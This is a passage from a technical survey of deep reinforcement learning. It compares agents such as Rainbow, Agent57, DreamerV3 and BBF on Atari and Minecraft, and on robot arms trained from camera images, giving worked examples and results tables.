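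*Rainbow* reports a median human-normalised score across 57 games of 79% for DQN, 117% to 164% for agents with one or two of the changes to DQN that Rainbow combines, and 223% for Rainbow itself. Rainbow matched DQN's final median after 7 million frames, which took less than ten hours on one graphics processor (GPU). The full 200 million frames took about ten days per game, so training once on all 57 games takes about 570 GPU-days. Rainbow's median fell to 153% when the test games began from positions that human players had reached, so part of its skill depended on being in situations that its own play had led to.

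The researchers then removed one change at a time. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step targets hurt performance most, and the full agent beat both reduced versions in 53 of the 57 games. Removing distributional learning had the next largest effect, though it made no difference during the first 40 million frames. Removing the noisy layers lowered scores a lot in several games and raised them slightly in others. Removing the dueling network or double Q-learning made little difference to the median score.

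Double Q-learning may still be useful in other agents. Rainbow can't predict a return above 10, and its actual returns were often higher, so it tended to underestimate them. The Rainbow paper suggests that this cap already counteracts the overestimation that double Q-learning is meant to fix.

### Training the policy directly

Q-learning gets its policy from estimated values. A policy-gradient method instead trains a network to output a probability for each action, and makes actions more likely if they turn out well. The actor-critic version also trains a critic, which estimates the value V(s) of the current screen. After each action, the algorithm calculates how much better things went than the critic expected:

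A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It then changes the policy's weights by

learning rate × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of the action the agent took, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. Suppose the critic valued a Pong screen at 0.5, the agent moved up without scoring, and the critic values the next screen at 0.8. At γ = 0.99, the advantage is 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.292, so moving up becomes more likely. A negative advantage would make it less likely. The critic also moves its estimate of the first screen towards 0.792.

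This update assumes that the current policy chose the action, so the agent can't simply learn from a million stored steps as DQN does. Training on one game as it unfolds would again give the agent nearly identical examples. The usual solution is to play many copies of the game at once, so each update covers many different situations.

A3C (2016) runs one worker on each processor core, each with its own copy of the game. Each worker plays a few steps, calculates an update and applies it to a shared set of weights without waiting for the others. This keeps every core busy and doesn't need a GPU, but some updates are based on weights that other workers have since changed.

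PPO (2017) collects a batch of play from all the copies using the same weights, then trains on the batch several times. Repeated training could move the policy too far from the one that produced the data, so PPO limits how much changing an action's probability can improve the training objective. With a common limit of 20%, if an action had a probability of 0.5 and turned out well, that example stops raising the probability once it passes 0.6.

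IMPALA (2018) separates playing from training. Many actors play and send sequences of steps to a central learner, which updates the network's weights on a GPU. The actors' weights lag behind the learner's, so the learner corrects for this by counting actions less if it would now choose them less often. If an actor chose an action with probability 0.4 and the learner would now choose it with probability 0.2, the correction factor is 0.5. This design can use many machines, but it needs enough computing power to keep both the actors and the learner busy.

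When games started from human positions, A3C had a median score of 116%, compared with 68% for DQN and 153% for Rainbow. A3C beat Rainbow in some games, including Breakout (682 against 380). *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports medians of 173% for PPO and 233% for IMPALA across 56 games. It also reports 177% for DQN, more than double DQN's median in the Rainbow experiments, so its percentages can't be compared directly with Rainbow's.

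### Memory and planning

R2D2 (2018) went back to Q-learning but added a recurrent layer, which carries a list of numbers from one step to the next. The agent can use these numbers to keep track of things that have left the screen, such as an enemy that would drop out of DQN's input after a fifth of a second. Many actors fill a shared replay memory with sequences of play, stored with the recurrent layer's numbers. Because an earlier version of the network produced those numbers, R2D2 first refreshes them by running the current network over the start of the sequence, then trains only on the rest.

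This takes more computing power. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) reports that recurrence slowed R2D2's updates by 38%. Ape-X, an earlier agent that also had many actors and one learner, used more than 100 processors to train on a billion frames in 120 hours.

MuZero (2019) plans ahead with a learned model of the game. One network turns the recent images into a hidden state, a list of numbers. A second predicts the reward and the next hidden state from a hidden state and a possible action. A third estimates how good a hidden state is and which actions look promising from it. MuZero uses these networks to simulate sequences of actions before each move, searching mostly through the promising ones.

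Suppose action X earns a reward of 1 immediately and leads to a state worth 3, while action Y earns nothing and leads to a state worth 3.5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, X is worth 3.97 and Y is worth 3.47, so X looks better. Searching one step further might reveal that Y allows a second action that earns 2 and leads to a state worth 4. Y's value then rises to 0.99 × (2 + 0.99 × 4) = 5.90, so MuZero's search favors Y.

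Training compares the predictions with the rewards the agent later received, and adjusts the third network to favour the actions the search chose. The model doesn't have to reproduce the screen, so it can leave out details that don't affect rewards, values or actions. Unlike the search program in the first Atari experiments, MuZero doesn't need a copy of the emulator to try out moves.

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that R2D2 passed the human baseline in 52 of the 57 games and MuZero in 51. In the remaining games, the two agents often failed to learn at all.

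### Rewards for novelty

Agent57 builds on R2D2 and on a later agent, Never Give Up, which rewards itself for seeing new things. It calculates the extra reward at each step as

episodic novelty × min(max(α, 1), 5)

Episodic novelty measures how different the current screen is from others in the same game, so going back and forth between two places soon brings no extra reward. The factor α measures how unfamiliar the screen is compared with everything seen in training. To calculate it, the agent trains one network to imitate the output of a second network whose random weights never change. The imitation is poor on unfamiliar screens, so a large error indicates a new one. If episodic novelty is 0.5, the extra reward is 0.5 for a completely familiar screen and can rise to 2.5 for one the agent has hardly ever seen.

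The algorithm multiplies this reward by a number β and adds it to the game's own reward. A large β makes the agent explore, and a β of zero makes it play only for points. Never Give Up trained a family of policies with different values of β but gave each the same amount of play. This helped in games with rare rewards and hurt in some others. In Surround, R2D2 got the best possible score, while Never Give Up did about as well as random play.

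Badia and colleagues added a controller to each actor that decides how much to explore. At the start of every game, it chooses one of 32 policies, each with its own β and discount factor. It favors policies that have recently earned high game scores, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, but during training it picks at random half the time. Exploratory policies can therefore be used more early on and give way later to policies that score well. Badia and colleagues also used separate networks to predict game rewards and novelty rewards, because a single network often became unstable when the two differed greatly in size or frequency.

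The discount factors range from 0.99 to 0.9999. This difference matters in Skiing, where the player races downhill through gates and each missed gate adds five seconds to the final time, but the reward arrives only at the end. A reward 1,000 steps away has almost no value at γ = 0.99, but it keeps 90% of its value at γ = 0.9999, so an early mistake can affect what the agent learns.

Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human baseline in all 57 games. It needed 90 billion frames per game, which is 450 times as many as DQN used and equivalent to nearly 48 years of continuous play.

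### Exploration in Montezuma's Revenge

Later experiments suggest that agents score zero in Montezuma's Revenge because they explore poorly, rather than because their networks can't make out the ladders and the skull. Clark and colleagues' agent, Beyond the Rainbow (BTR), uses the larger image network introduced with IMPALA. That network accounted for most of BTR's gain over Rainbow on a five-game test, where Rainbow averaged 358%, Rainbow with the larger network 630%, and BTR 774%. BTR beats or equals the human baseline in 52 of 60 games but still scores zero in Montezuma's Revenge, which Clark and colleagues attribute to the lack of any component designed for exploration.

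*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) describes Wayfarer, an agent that explores with options, which are learned behaviours that last for several steps. An agent gets much further by choosing at random among options such as "go right and down the ladder" than by choosing at random among joystick positions.

Wayfarer derives its own options from five features of the screen that one of its networks learns. These features change slowly during play, and large changes in them often mean that the agent has moved to a different part of the game. For each feature, Wayfarer trains one option to increase it and another to decrease it, giving ten options. In Freeway, where the player crosses a road, some features might just track the traffic. To discourage this, Wayfarer also trains the network to infer from two screens which action the agent took,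 which directs it towards things the agent controls. A separate network learns from the game's rewards when to use an option and when to choose a single action.

Reaching the first key in Montezuma's Revenge takes about 70 decisions with ordinary actions, but only a handful with options. Lintunen and Machado also took two options learned early in training, when the agent had seen only the first room, and tried them in other rooms. The options still led the character down ladders and along ropes, and avoided skulls. Lintunen and Machado chose these examples by hand, so the test doesn't show how often options transfer, but it does show that the network could recognise important objects before the agent had learned to play the game well.

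Wayfarer's median score over five runs was 5,108, compared with 4,753 for the human baseline and zero for DQN and Rainbow. Its mean was lower, at 4,187, so it doesn't reliably beat the human. Across ten difficult games, its median score after 100 million frames was 2.5 times that of a version without options.

Obstacles other than exploration remained. In Skiing, Wayfarer scored −29,730, worse than random play at −17,098, even though the reward is easy to find because every run ends with one. In Pitfall!, Wayfarer learned to cross holes and use ladders but never scored above zero. In Beam Rider, it did worse than DQN.

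### The leading agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons often use the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the results without the highest and lowest quarters. It is less sensitive than an ordinary mean to games in which agents score far above people. BTR, for example, scores about 5,400% of the human baseline in Atlantis. Its mean across 60 games is 2,157%, while its IQM is 736%.

By this measure, MEME and DreamerV3 tied for the lead in Clark and colleagues' comparison, at 960% after 200 million frames. MEME is a successor to Agent57 with a larger network and more weight updates per frame of play. In Alien, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports a score of 41,049 for MEME after 200 million frames and 3,094 for Agent57 after a billion. Agent57's score rose to 252,890 after 90 billion frames. DreamerV3 (2023) trains its policy in a learned world model, and training on one game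 takes 7.7 days on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

BTR's IQM is lower, at 740%, but it trains in under 12 hours on a desktop computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card. Rainbow takes 35 hours on the same kind of computer. BTR plays 64 copies of the game at once and makes one large update for every 64 steps, so it makes 781,000 updates in total, compared with Rainbow's 12.5 million. Training BTR takes 52 hours on an older desktop with an RTX 3070 and 22 hours on a data-centre machine with an A100. The A100 machine is slower than the RTX 4090 desktop because running the games takes more time than training the network, and desktop processors run the games faster.

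The table lists the main results. Percentages are human-normalised scores.

| Agent | Year | Frames per game | Result | Hardware or time per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 200 million | Median 79%, 57 games | About 10 days, one GPU |
| Rainbow | 2017 | 200 million | Median 223%, 57 games | About 10 days, one GPU |
| R2D2 | 2018 | Billions | Above human in 52 of 57 games | Many parallel actors |
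| MuZero | 2019 | Billions | Above human in 51 of 57 games | Many parallel actors |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 90 billion | Above human in all 57 games | Many parallel actors |
| MEME | 2022 | 200 million | IQM 960% | Not reported |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 200 million | IQM 960% | 7.7 days, one A100 |
| BTR | 2024 | 200 million | IQM 740%, median 469% | Under 12 hours, desktop |
| Wayfarer | 2026 | 200 million | Median 69%, ten hard games | One copy of the game |

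The rows don't form a single ranking because Clark and colleagues use the best test result from each training run, while Lintunen and Machado average the last tenth of training. Wayfarer's 69% also comes only from games that researchers selected for their difficulty. On those games, it performed about as well as DreamerV3 and better than Rainbow, even though Rainbow, unlike Wayfarer, received information about lives during training.

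Other candidates lead on other measures. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a mean of 11,236% for an agent called LBC, but LBC averages 77% on a scale where 100% is the human world record. The 2025 work on diffusion policies reports an IQM of 498% for its own agent and 317% for IMPALA in the same experiments. The 498% is below BTR's figure, but the two come from different test set-ups.

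A newer approach is to learn the training algorithm itself. The paper *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) replaces the hand-written update rule with a neural network and adjusts that network to make a large population of agents learn faster. One version of the rule, developed on 57 Atari games, also trained agents in other environments, with reported results that match or beat those of existing methods. Finding the rule required running hundreds of agents in parallel, but others can now use a published version without repeating the search.

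These specialised agents remain competitive with general-purpose models on Atari. *AtariBench* (2026) compares vision-language models, which take images and text as input, with agents trained separately on each game by a parallel form of PPO. The specialised agents came first in 14 of 16 games, but each test lasted only 30 seconds, so the results are weak evidence about performance in long games such as Montezuma's Revenge.

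For someone with one desktop computer and a game that gives frequent rewards, BTR offers the best balance of score and computation among these agents. DreamerV3 scores higher but needs several days on a data-centre GPU. It also makes progress in Montezuma's Revenge, with a median score of 2,524. When rewards are very rare, Wayfarer's results suggest that it is worth adding an exploration method before using a larger network or more frames.

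## Choosing an algorithm when experience is scarce

DQN played each Atari game for 38 days. Few tasks outside a simulator allow that much practice, so many researchers have looked for agents that learn from far less. Their usual test is Atari 100k, which the developers of an agent called SimPLe introduced in 2019. It allows 100,000 agent steps in each of 26 games. A step lasts four frames and the console shows 60 frames a second, so the agent plays for

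100,000 × 4 ÷ 60 = 6,667 seconds

or about 1.9 hours. That is close to the human tester's practice time and a 500th of DQN's. As Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, point out, the 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory. Montezuma's Revenge is not among them.

### Why reward alone trains an encoder slowly

The encoder is the part of the network that turns an image into a short list of features. In DQN, the encoder and the layers after it have nearly 1.7 million weights, which occupy 54 million bits. The only outside information about how to set them is one reward per step. A clipped reward has three possible values, so it carries at most 1.6 bits, and 100,000 rewards carry at most 160,000 bits. This comparison is rough because the weights don't need to be exact, but the rewards also carry less than the maximum because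 most of them are zero. A game of Pong has at most 41 scoring events, often spread over thousands of steps.

Q-learning also trains on its own value estimates, which are almost random at first. The network can't estimate the value of a screen well until its filters detect the ball, but the errors in its estimates do little to make a filter detect the ball until those estimates are roughly right.

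The images give the agent much more to learn from than the score does, because every step brings a new image of 7,056 pixels, whether or not the agent scores. Researchers have used these images in three main ways: altering them at random, adding prediction tasks, and learning a model of the game.

### The gap between pixels and the true state

The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated physics tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. It can supply either camera images or the true state, a short list of positions and speeds, so researchers can measure directly how much harder images make learning. The actions are forces on joints, and the highest possible score is 1,000. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared the two inputs using soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method that learns from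 stored steps and gives a bonus for varied actions. The paper also listed results for PlaNet, an early agent that plans with a world model learned from images.

| Task | SAC from pixels | SAC from state | PlaNet from pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 33 | 974 | 949 |
| Reacher, easy | 121 | 953 | 949 |
| Cheetah, run | 366 | 836 | 701 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 593 | 981 | 861 |
| Finger, spin | 645 | 945 | 659 |
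| Cartpole, swing up | 758 | 860 | 802 |

SAC averaged 925 when trained on the state and 419 when trained on pixels for the same number of episodes. PlaNet averaged 820 from pixels, so the images contained most of the information the tasks required, and SAC's main problem was learning to extract it.

Later agents narrowed the gap between learning from pixels and learning from the state. *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL* (2020) adds a prediction loss to SAC. On most tasks, the resulting agent did about as well from pixels as ordinary SAC did from the state. It did better on two tasks, perhaps because predicting what happens next gave it more useful features than the raw positions and speeds.

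*EfficientZero V2* (2024) reports average scores of 726 from images and 723 from the state across 20 tasks, but the agents learning from images had twice as many steps. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) gives the same ratio as standard, with budgets of a million steps from images and 500,000 from the state. The *EfficientZero V2* results also differed widely between tasks. A four-legged robot learning to walk scored 926 from the state and 433 from images, while a finger turning an object to a difficult target scored 374 from the state and 795 from images. This algorithm therefore needed roughly twice as much experience on average to learn from images, but much more in some tasks.

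### Shifting the images

A network that trains repeatedly on a small set of screens can fit irrelevant details, such as the exact pixels that the ball covered when the agent won a point. To reduce this problem, RAD and DrQ, both from 2020, randomly alter the images each time the program draws them from memory.

DrQ pads each side of the 84 × 84 image with four pixels by repeating the edge pixels, then crops an 84 × 84 square at a random position. This shifts the image by up to four pixels in each direction, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 possible versions. All the images in a stack shift together, so the motion between them is preserved. The action and reward don't change, so the network learns that a slightly shifted screen has the same Q-values. It would need many more games to learn this from rewards alone.

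The method depends on choosing image changes that leave the correct action the same. In Pong, shifting the screen doesn't affect the correct action, but turning it upside down would swap "up" and "down".

DrQ also averages the network's value estimates over several shifts of the same screen. If the estimates for the next screen are 5.8 under one shift and 6.2 under another, the target uses 6.0. RAD changes only the learning algorithm's input. It has a wider choice of alterations than DrQ, including random crops and colour changes.

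Neither method needs much extra computation. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lists a median human-normalised score of 27% for DrQ on Atari 100k. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) lists 31% for a version of DrQ in which other researchers had changed only the settings. Small differences between agents on this benchmark may therefore reflect tuning more than the methods.

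### Predicting more than the return

An auxiliary loss trains the encoder on an additional task. In SAC-AE, the agent that Yarats and colleagues developed, the task is to rebuild the image. The encoder turns an image o into a vector z, and a decoder tries to recover the image from z. Training reduces

L = −log p(o | z)

where p(o | z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the real image. With the usual assumptions, this amounts to reducing the squared difference between the real and rebuilt pixels.

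Lange and Riedmiller trained an autoencoder before training the policy. Yarats and colleagues tried a similar arrangement with SAC, alternating between the two. Updating the autoencoder more often improved scores, but the agent still fell short of SAC trained from the state, because nothing made the features useful for the task. When they also let SAC's errors adjust the encoder, training became unstable because the autoencoder added random noise to z and the policy's training signal kept changing. SAC-AE therefore uses an autoencoder without noise and lets the critic's errors, but not the policy's, adjust the encoder. This supports Mnih and colleagues' argument that errors in the Q-values should shape the image filters, although here the filters also needed training on reconstruction.

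Rebuilding pixels gives little weight to a small ball. CURL (2020) uses a contrastive loss instead, which trains the encoder to recognise two crops of the same screen. The encoder turns one crop into a vector q, and a slowly changing copy of the encoder turns the other into a vector k₊. Other screens in the batch supply vectors that don't match. In simplified form, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(q · k₊) / sum of exp(q · k) over all the vectors k ]

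where q · k measures how similar two vectors are. If the matching pair scores 2 and three other pairs score 0, the fraction is 7.39 / 10.39 = 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. If all four pairs score the same, the loss is 1.39. The encoder can reduce the loss by representing whatever distinguishes one screen from another. In Pong that includes the ball's position, but also the score at the top of the screen, which is no help in hitting the ball.

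SPR (2020) trains a small network to predict the features of each of the next five screens from the features of the current screen and the actions the agent took. The loss measures how far these predictions are from the features that a slowly changing copy of the encoder calculates from the real screens. This favours features that help predict the future, such as the ball's position and speed. An encoder could also make prediction easy by giving every screen the same features, but SPR prevents this in practice by never adjusting the copy to reduce the loss.

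In Ye and colleagues' comparison, SPR has a mean score of 70% on Atari 100k, against 38% for CURL and 36% for DrQ. SPR combines its prediction loss with random image changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction. Schwarzer and colleagues tested this better by removing SPR's loss from their own, much stronger agent, and its performance dropped substantially. They note that this seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that such losses don't improve learning from pixels. The benefit may depend on the agent and on how much data it has.

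### Practising inside a learned model

A world model predicts what the game will do next, so an agent can practise without using real steps. SimPLe trains a network to predict the next screen from recent screens and an action, then trains a policy with PPO on the predicted screens. Its mean score on Atari 100k was 44% and its median was 14%. Other researchers soon showed that Rainbow, with suitable settings, did about as well without a world model. One version of Rainbow had a lower mean, 26%, but a higher median, 20%.

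MuZero plans with a learned model of hidden states, but its mean score was 56% with only two hours of play. Ye and colleagues argue that rewards, values and the search's choices give the model too little to learn from. Their agent, EfficientZero, adds a loss similar to SPR's that compares the predicted next hidden state with the one calculated from the real next screen. This comparison involves at least several hundred numbers instead of one reward.

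EfficientZero makes two other changes to MuZero. It predicts the total reward over a sequence of steps instead of each reward separately, because the exact timing of a reward can be hard to predict. When the player misses the ball in Pong, for example, the point will clearly be lost soon, but the exact step is hard to predict. EfficientZero also searches again with its current networks when it calculates targets from old play, which reduces its reliance on rewards from old policies.

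The full agent had a mean score of 194% and a median of 109%. Without the comparison of hidden states, these fell to 88% and 34%. Predicting each reward separately gave 148% and 55%, and leaving out the correction for old play gave 147% and 84%. Ye and colleagues also trained a decoder to turn hidden states back into screens. It produced recognisable screens from the model's predictions only when the agent had trained with the comparison, so the comparison probably raised scores by making those predictions more accurate.

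Dreamer agents use their world model to train a policy instead of searching before every move. DreamerV3 works as follows:

1. **From image to latent state.** A recurrent vector h summarises earlier images and actions. An encoder combines h with the current image to produce a code z, made up of 32 choices with 32 options each. Together, h and z form the latent state.
2. **Training the model.** One network predicts z from h alone, without the image, and training brings its prediction closer to the code based on the image. Other networks use the latent state to rebuild the image and to predict the reward and whether the game has ended.
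3. **Imagined rollout.** The program starts from latent states in stored play. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state and reward, and the process repeats for 15 steps. It needs neither the emulator nor any images.
4. **Policy update.** A critic estimates the value V of each latent state. The program works backwards through the rollout to calculate returns, then makes actions more likely if their returns exceeded the critic's estimates. The critic trains on the same returns.

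The return at each imagined step is

Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁]

where γ = 0.997 and λ = 0.95. The λ controls how much the return relies on later predicted rewards compared with the critic's estimate of the next state. For example, suppose a rollout has only two steps. The first earns nothing, the second earns 1, and the critic values the final state at 2. The return from the second step is 1 + 0.997 × 2 = 2.994. If the critic values the state in between at 2.5, the return from the first step is 0.997 × (0.05 × 2.5 + 0.95 × 2.994) = 2.96. If the critic had estimated 2.4 for the starting state, the first action did better than expected by 0.56 and becomes more likely.

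With DreamerV3's standard settings, one update starts from 1,024 stored steps and produces 15,360 imagined ones. The imagined steps are less useful when the world model is inaccurate, because a policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Errors also build up over long rollouts, which is a reason to keep them short.

The world model in DIAMOND (2024) is a diffusion model, which generates full images by starting with random noise and removing it in stages. It bases each new screen on recent screens and actions, and the policy trains on the generated screens. DIAMOND's developers wanted to preserve small visual details that a compact code might lose, such as the ball in Pong. They reported a mean of 146%, but generating images takes a lot of computing time. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports that training on an RTX 3090 graphics card takes 145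 to 150 hours per game for DIAMOND and 4 to 4.5 hours for DreamerV3.

### Why more updates can damage a network

An agent can also train on each stored step more often. The replay ratio, the number of updates per agent step, is 0.25 for DQN and 8 for BBF (Bigger, Better, Faster), an agent from Schwarzer and colleagues. BBF uses each step about 256 times, compared with eight for DQN, and makes about 800,000 updates from two hours of play.

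That many updates would harm most agents. The network would fit the first few minutes of play too closely and then adapt poorly to new experience, a problem called loss of plasticity. One cause is that units stop responding. If a unit's weighted sum is negative for every screen, its output is always zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then have no effect on the loss, so the training signal can't make it respond again.

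Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, found that a few weights grow much larger than the rest. They measured this by dividing the largest absolute weight in each layer by the 99th percentile of that layer's absolute weights. The result increased as they raised the replay ratio from 1 to 4, especially in the layers after the convolutional ones.

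BBF counters the damage by resetting the network every 40,000 updates, or about 20 times in a run. Each reset gives the final layers new random weights and moves the convolutional weights halfway towards random values. The replay memory stays intact, so the network can relearn from all the play so far with working units and no bias towards the earliest games.

Value estimates are poor just after a reset, so BBF initially adds up ten real rewards before using an estimate. Over the next 10,000 updates, it reduces the number of rewards to three and raises the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997. This makes learning fast at first and more accurate later. BBF also penalises large weights.

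These measures let BBF benefit from a bigger network. BBF uses IMPALA's image network with each layer four times as wide. SR-SPR, the agent that Schwarzer and colleagues developed into BBF, also resets its network but performs worse when the network is much larger. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks the larger network as the most important part of BBF, followed by the extra updates and the resets. This ranking is a little misleading because the larger network depends on the other two to work well.

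Resets can also erase useful features. Chen and colleagues tested them on four games with their own agent and saw a clear improvement only in Alien. Raising the replay ratio to 8 helped in Bank Heist but hurt in Breakout. BBF's average over 26 games rises with the replay ratio, so frequent updates seem worthwhile in general, but the best ratio varies between games.

### Results after two hours of play

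The table gives human-normalised scores on Atari 100k, including the interquartile mean (IQM). A dash means that the comparisons used here give no figure.

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median | IQM | Compute per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 44% | 14% | – | – |
| CURL | 2020 | 38% | 18% | – | – |
| DrQ, retuned | 2020 | 47% | 31% | 28% | – |
| SPR | 2020 | 62% | 40% | 34% | – |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 194% | 109% | 102% | 8.5 hours, 4 GPUs and about 512 processor cores |
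| SR-SPR | 2022 | 127% | 69% | 63% | About 24 hours, a quarter of an A100 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 112% | 49% | – | 4 to 4.5 hours, one RTX 3090 |
| BBF | 2023 | 225% | 92% | 105% | 10 hours, half an A100 |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | 146% | – | – | 145 to 150 hours, one RTX 3090 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 243% | 129% | – | – |
| MeanQ-BBF | 2026 | – | – | 96% | About 8 times BBF's GPU time at the same replay ratio |

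SPR's mean score is 62% here and 70% in Ye and colleagues' comparison. The lower figure is probably more reliable because it averages 100 runs per game. EfficientZero's scores come from only three runs per game.

MeanQ-BBF, which Feigenbaum and colleagues developed, is the most recent agent in the table. It trains five BBF networks, each with its own replay memory, and averages their Q-values. If the five networks made independent errors of the same typical size, averaging would reduce the error to 45% of one network's. In practice the errors are partly shared, so the reduction is smaller.

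At a replay ratio of 2, MeanQ-BBF had an IQM of 96% and BBF had 84%. A single BBF network with slightly more weights than MeanQ-BBF's five networks combined scored 72%, so extra size alone didn't produce the gain. But MeanQ-BBF beat BBF in only 15 of the 26 games. Raising BBF's replay ratio from 2 to 8 looks like a better use of computation. It gave an IQM of 105% in Schwarzer and colleagues' tests, and their timings imply that it takes about four times as long. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect their agent to improve at a higher ratio too, but they lacked the computing power to try it.

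*Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a human-normalised score of 110% for a single model that plays all the games, after roughly 3.5 hours of training per game on RTX 4090 graphics cards. Training one model for all the games is harder than training a separate network for each.

EfficientZero V2 scores 20.8 in Pong, close to the maximum of 21, and beats the human baseline in 15 of the 26 games. But it scores zero in Freeway, where the human scored about 30, and about 100 in Private Eye, where the human scored almost 70,000. No agent in the table with a published score for Private Eye reached 1,000. An agent can therefore have a high average on this benchmark and still learn almost nothing in some games.

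For someone with one GPU, BBF is a sensible first choice for games like these. At a replay ratio of 2, it needs about 1.25 hours on a full A100. An agent with a world model makes more sense when real steps are so hard to collect that extra computation hardly matters, or when actions are continuous, as in the control tasks. BBF chooses from a fixed list of actions, while DreamerV3 and EfficientZero V2 can handle both discrete and continuous actions.

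### Diamonds in Minecraft

In Minecraft, players explore a large three-dimensional world made of blocks. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, make an iron pickaxe and then find a diamond deep underground. Danijar Hafner and colleagues used this task to test two Dreamer agents that learned from very different sources of experience.

DreamerV3 learned to play Minecraft without examples of human play. In each episode, it earned a reward the first time it reached each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond. Hafner and colleagues reported that every agent they trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, which is about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. The result shows that the agent can learn a long task from scratch, but not that it can do so from little experience.

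The agent also had help that human players don't get. Besides the image, it received its health and a list of the items it carried. It chose from a short list of actions that included commands for making tools, and blocks broke faster than in the normal game.

Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues published in 2025, learned to play Minecraft entirely from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It first learned a world model and a policy that imitated the players. It then improved the policy with reinforcement learning inside the model, without playing the real game. In tests in the real game, it used only images as input and acted through the mouse and keyboard. It found diamonds in about 0.7% of hour-long episodes and made an iron pickaxe in about 29%.

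Dreamer 4 needed no new experience of its own, which is useful where practice is dangerous or expensive but recordings already exist. It did not need less experience overall, because the recordings are nearly twice as long as DreamerV3's 58 days of play. The human players also knew how to find diamonds, so Dreamer 4 did not have to discover this by exploring. A policy learned only from recordings may fail in situations they don't cover, a risk that Schwarzer and colleagues describe. DreamerV3 could discover such mistakes by playing and then correct its model, whereas Dreamer 4 would need new recordings or some practice in the real game.

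## Training from cameras and in three-dimensional worlds

An Atari emulator can pause while the agent chooses an action, and it always supplies a clean picture of the whole screen. For a robot with a camera, the world keeps moving while the computer processes an image, the same object looks different in different light, and the robot's arm can hide the thing it is reaching for. In a three-dimensional game, the agent sees only what is in front of it and has to remember the rest. Practice on a robot is also slow, because it can't run faster than real time, and it wears out the robot's parts. Many researchers have eased these problems by giving the learning algorithm extra information during training that the finished policy doesn't need.

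### A robot arm trained with known positions

Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, trained the two-armed PR2 robot to hang a coat hanger on a rack, put a block into a shape-sorting cube, fit the claw of a toy hammer under a nail and screw a cap onto a bottle. They trained a separate network for each task. Each network's input was a colour image, the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, and the position and speed of the gripper. The network set the torque (turning force) at each of the arm's seven joints twenty times a second. Only the image showed where the rack, cube, nail or bottle was.

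Training used much more than pixels and a reward:

- **The true position of the target object.** The robot usually held this object in its left gripper, so software could calculate its position from the angles of the left arm.
- **A thousand labelled images.** The convolutional layers first learned to estimate the object's position from these.
- **Filters from another network.** The first layer started with filters from a network trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection.
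- **A detailed cost.** At every moment, the algorithm knew how far points on the gripper were from where they should be.

The method, guided policy search, splits learning into two stages. First, simple controllers learn the task by trial and error, each for one position of the object. They calculate the torques as weighted sums of the numbers in the true state, so they need few trials. The network then learns to produce the same torques from the image by supervised learning. The algorithm alternates between the two stages and penalises controllers whose torques differ greatly from the network's, since the network may be unable to copy them. Only the controllers move the robot during training, so a partly trained network never controls it.

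The network also has a layer for locating features in the image. The last convolutional layer produces 32 maps, each 109 × 109. The next layer turns each map into probabilities that add up to 1 and uses them to calculate an average position. If a map gives 80% to column 30 and 20% to column 40, the average is column 32. The later layers receive 32 points, which can mark features such as a corner of the cube, instead of about 380,000 numbers. With this layer, the average error in estimating the cube's position was 1.3 cm, compared with 4.8 cm for a network with an ordinary fully connected layer.

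Each task took between 156 and 288 trials of five seconds. Training lasted three to four hours, most of it computation.

Levine and colleagues compared end-to-end training with a version that kept the pretrained vision layers fixed and trained only the layers after them. The table gives success rates for object positions used in training, first in the usual scene and then in a changed one, for example with clutter on the tabletop.

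| Task | End to end | Fixed vision layers | End to end, changed scene | Fixed vision layers, changed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 100% | 89% | 100% | 83% |
| Shape-sorting cube | 96% | 70% | 88% | 40% |
| Toy hammer | 91% | 62% | 78% | 53% |
| Bottle cap | 89% | 56% | 63% | 28% |

Another version passed only the estimated position to the control layers. It never got the block into the cube, because the estimate was off by about a centimetre and the task allowed only a few millimetres.

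These results support Mnih and colleagues' argument for end-to-end training, although here the training signal came from the controllers' actions and the filters started from pretrained weights.

The policies did badly when the background changed drastically or when clutter touched or hid the object. Levine and colleagues had to cover the robot's left arm with cloth so that the network wouldn't learn to find the object by looking at the arm.

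### Learning to grasp from 580,000 attempts

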